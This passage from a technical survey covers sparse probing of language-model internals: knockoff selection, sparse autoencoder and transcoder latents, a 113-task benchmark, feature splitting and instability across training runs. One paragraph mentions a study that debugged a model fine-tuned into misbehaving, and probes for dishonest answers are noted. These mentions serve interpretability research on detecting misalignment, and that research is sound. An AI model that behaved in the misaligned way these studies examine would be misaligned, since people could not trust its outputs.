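A decoy adds no predictive information once the relevant neurons are known, so it counts as irrelevant here. Its knockoff correlates with the relevant neurons just as strongly, so either one is equally likely to score higher. Near-copies are still a problem because the method may select none of them. Each adds almost nothing to the others, and its knockoff must be almost identical to it.

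*Panning for Gold* (2016) extended knockoffs to datasets with more variables than examples and to labels that depend on the variables in any way, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the variables. Probing makes this easier because a researcher can estimate the distribution from activations on as much unlabelled text as needed. The distribution is still complicated, though, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

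*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder latents in Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. With a target of 10% false selections, it selected 129 latents. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian approximation, which fits the latents poorly because they are never negative and are exactly zero on many inputs, so the true rate of false selections could be higher than 10%. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% target applies to the average over repeated experiments, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false.

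The guarantee concerns only the selected latents' association with the label, although Enkhbayar presents them as real computational patterns. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, the networks encoded the tense of sentences even though tense could not help with their task. A neuron that carried unique information about tense in such a network would be a correct selection, however little the network used it.

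## Is sparse selection more reliable with autoencoder features?

A sparse probe on neurons can do well only if a few neurons encode the property. Superposition can prevent this, because a feature may be a direction that involves hundreds of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to find such directions, so that a probe can select features instead of neurons. So far they have made the selected units easier to interpret but haven't made probes consistently more accurate. A researcher may also find different features with two SAEs trained on the same data.

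### From activations to latents

An SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, and $d_j$ is that latent's direction. Training uses no labels. It brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ with few latents active, either by adding an L1 penalty on $z$ or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries (the TopK design). A researcher then fits a sparse probe with the latents as the columns of the activation matrix.

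Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, in which five features share two dimensions, shows how this can help. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation vector's projections onto the five feature directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only the first latent active, so a probe for feature 1 would need one latent instead of both original coordinates. In a real layer, the same change of basis might replace thousands of weights with a few.

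The encoder applies the same thresholds to every input, however, and this causes mistakes. If only feature 2 is active but its strength is 5, the projection onto direction 1 is 1.55, so latent 1 is active even though feature 1 is absent. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoid this by solving a separate problem for each input:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\|x - b - \sum_j a_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j .$$

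This is a lasso with non-negative weights, where the activation vector is the target and the dictionary's directions are the columns. In the pentagon, it would use only latent 2.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with known features. With 3,072 features, replacing a trained SAE's encoder with this calculation raised the average correlation between latents and true features from 0.83 to 0.98. It didn't help when the SAE had learned the wrong directions. For a TopK SAE trained on 12,288 features, the correlation was 0.02 with either method.

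An SAE also can't add information, because it computes its latents from $x$, and it loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. A dense probe on the original activations therefore has at least as much information available as a probe on the latents.

### More columns, and features in pieces

The largest SAEs in the studies below have about a million latents, compared with 16,384 neurons in a layer of Pythia 6.9B. At a million probes per second, trying every set of three would take 8 days for the neurons and more than 5,000 years for the latents.

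A larger dictionary may also divide one feature among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on CLIP, a model that processes images. In a small dictionary, a single latent responded to golden retrievers. One four times as large had six latents with similar directions, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. In Pythia-160M, one latent for plants likewise became several for species, cultivation and flowers. These examples come from their own method, and standard SAEs mostly kept the broad latent at both sizes.

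Splitting makes selection harder even when every piece is accurate. Suppose one latent has activation 1 on every text about baseball and 0 on all others, so its mean difference is 1. If a larger SAE splits it into six latents, each active on a different sixth of the baseball texts, their mean differences are only about 0.17. A loosely related latent that is active on 60% of each kind of baseball text and 40% of other texts has a mean difference of 0.2, so it now ranks above all six, although together they identify every baseball text. The lasso can fail here too, because the total in the irrepresentable condition rises from 0.2 to 1.2, above the limit of 1, unless the researcher rescales the latents.

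Dictionaries can also contain near-duplicates. When Choi and colleagues trained a version of their method without a penalty on similar latents on Pythia-160M, 3,191 of the 12,288 latents had near-duplicates, compared with none when they added the penalty.

### The usual recipe

The usual way to build an SAE probe is to rank the latents by mean difference, keep the top $k$, and fit an L1-penalised logistic probe on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used this method with $k = 1{,}024$ to detect spam and dishonest answers. They note that the ranking can favour latents with large activations, as it does with neurons, and cite earlier results in which normalising the latents helped when $k$ was below 32.

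This recipe has none of the slower methods' guarantees. The L1 penalty can drop irrelevant latents from the shortlist, but it can't bring back relevant ones that the ranking left out. The recipe doesn't prove that the chosen set of $k$ latents is the best one, and it doesn't limit the share of false selections as knockoffs do. Das and Kempe's bound for rankings doesn't apply either, because it assumes squared loss and a ranking by correlation.

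Similar shortlists are also used outside probing. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. They first kept only the latents whose activations differed most between the two versions, so they would have dropped any latent that affected the misbehaviour but whose activation changed only slightly.

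### A test on 113 tasks

The broadest test of SAE probes is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, including Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word tasks, detecting spam, and judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They probed the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, using public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Each SAE probe used $k = 16$ or $k = 128$ latents.

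Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to lose under normal conditions because of the information that SAEs discard. But when a good dense probe is hard to learn, a short list of meaningful latents might be a better starting point. They therefore tested four difficult conditions:

- few training examples
- very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples
- wrong labels in the training data
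- test examples from a different distribution, such as translations into French

They wanted to know how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing set of methods. The existing set $B$ contained logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, first from $B$ alone and then from $B$ together with the SAE probes $S$. The gain is the difference on the test data:

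$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B}\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the method chosen from each set. With more than 128 examples, they held out a fifth of them for validation. With fewer, they used cross-validation, and with three or fewer, they had to use the training score itself.

This procedure can make SAE probes look worse, and even make the gain negative, because every additional candidate is another chance to choose a probe that did well on the validation data by luck. The risk is greatest with very little data, when several methods often have perfect validation scores and the procedure breaks ties in favour of the SAE probe. But the design doesn't explain the overall result, because SAE probes still did worse when Kantamneni and colleagues directly compared the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe.

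Adding SAE probes gave no consistent gain in any of the four conditions. Under normal conditions, they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. Results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers repeated every test except the one with a different test distribution. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model, and the newer designs were not significantly better.

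On almost every task, accuracy kept rising as the probe used more latents, up to 512. Either these properties depend on more than a handful of latents, even in a dictionary built to separate features, or the mean-difference ranking doesn't find the right handful. The experiment didn't compare the ranking with a stronger selection method, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

One promising result depended on a weak baseline. When an SAE probe could use each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, it beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use all tokens too, through a learned weighting, the share fell to 8.7%.

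### Pruning spurious latents

A sparse SAE probe might fail on new kinds of text because it selected latents that matched the labels only by coincidence. If so, a researcher could read the latents' descriptions and remove the unsuitable ones, which is hard to do with the weights of a dense probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. One language model wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it, and another ranked the latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Removing low-ranked latents improved the probe on two tasks but not on the third. The improvements were small compared with the accuracy the probes had lost on the new text.

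The larger problem was that relevant latents didn't generalise. For the phrase "living room", the top latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate at all on the French phrase. No selection method could fix this, since the latent was a correct choice for the training data. The latents' descriptions were also unreliable. The latent that did best in French, with an AUROC of 0.65, was one the ranking had put last, and its description was about laboratory equipment.

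Other studies also found that SAE features generalise unevenly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features, and performance varied greatly across new datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar features. Performance recovered as the method moved from a fixed encoder towards solving for each input's latents separately, as in the pentagon example.

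Researchers disagree about whether such results count against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. The opposing view was that a complete, crisp decomposition should have done better. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree with Marks, accepting that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

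### Readable labels

SAE latents were most useful for finding faults in datasets. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a set of sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

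They then trained probes on the original labels and scored them against the majority verdicts. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression on the activations. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

Latents also revealed shortcuts in the datasets. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. For three news-topic tasks, another latent scored about 0.99, apparently by detecting the length of the text. A researcher who looked only at these scores might think the SAE had a latent for each topic.

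Ordinary probes can reveal such faults too. Logistic regression picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences, and when the researchers ran the probe that detects ChatGPT's writing on unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, say that finding them was considerably easier with SAEs, because public websites provide descriptions of the latents. They also doubt that their method for ordinary probes would find a shortcut that was only the second or third most important feature. An SAE probe lists its latents separately, so a researcher can examine each one.

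But the descriptions can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99 but was described as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Neurons against transcoder features

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. They tested eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In every model, sparse probes on neurons did at least as well as probes on transcoder features.

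The transcoders consistently did better on one group of tasks, the two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their larger test on 1,500 phrases. In that test, the neuron probes were highly accurate even though the selected neurons were not dedicated detectors. The selected transcoder features usually were, since the text that activated them most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A researcher is therefore much more likely to find a dedicated detector for a narrow concept among transcoder features, even though the probes' scores barely differ.

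Neurons may do better in models that have more of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only some of the groups for each token. The neurons selected from it passed the same check for 20.1% of phrases.

The results on the 113 tasks may be similar partly because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In most of the 13 transcoders they examined, neuron features make up about half of the active features in the later layers.

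### Different training runs, different latents

An SAE's latents depend partly on its random seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which only about 30% of latents had a close match in a second SAE trained on the same data. Two researchers who follow the same procedure may therefore select different latents because they trained separate SAEs.

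Delisle and Tan found that the latents that seem most important can be the least likely to have a match in another run. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

They trace this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. In the middle layers of their models, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction in infinitely many ways. For example, in two dimensions it can produce the vector $(1, 0)$ from one latent with that direction, or from two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 0.83. The vertical parts cancel, and any other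 mirrored pair that points partly to the right works equally well. Each run produces a different set. Removing one latent from the set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent looks important.

An L1 penalty discourages this, because the two latents have a total activation of 1.67, compared with 1 for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across all latents, though, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

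Removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy of sparse probes by less than one percentage point in every model. Delisle and Tan tested this on four text-classification tasks, selecting the 20 latents with the highest mutual information for each. The unstable latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so a ranking based on labels may rarely select them. The mean-difference ranking might select them more often, because it favours latents with large activations, but this test didn't include it.

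Choi and colleagues also found that more consistent dictionaries gave similar probing results. They compared their method with six SAE designs on two language models and two vision models. Their method raised the average similarity between matched directions in different runs by 17.6%, to 0.84. But on the 113 tasks, probes with five latents from Pythia-160M had an AUROC of 0.78 with their method and 0.74 to 0.80 with the six other designs. High accuracy therefore doesn't indicate that the selected latents would recur in another run.

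In transcoders, the latents that do recur are often copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point:

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur in a second run | Recurring latents that match a single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

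A transcoder about 32 times as large had only a little more than twice as many recurring latents. Most latents in a million-latent dictionary are therefore ones that a sparse probe could select in one run but would not find in the next.

A researcher can check a selected latent by training a second dictionary and looking for a similar direction. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, dictionaries that agreed more closely across runs also tended to match the true features more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. For real activations, whose true features are unknown, finding a similar direction again is useful evidence that the latent reflects the model and not just one training run. It doesn't show that the latent represents the property in the probe's labels.
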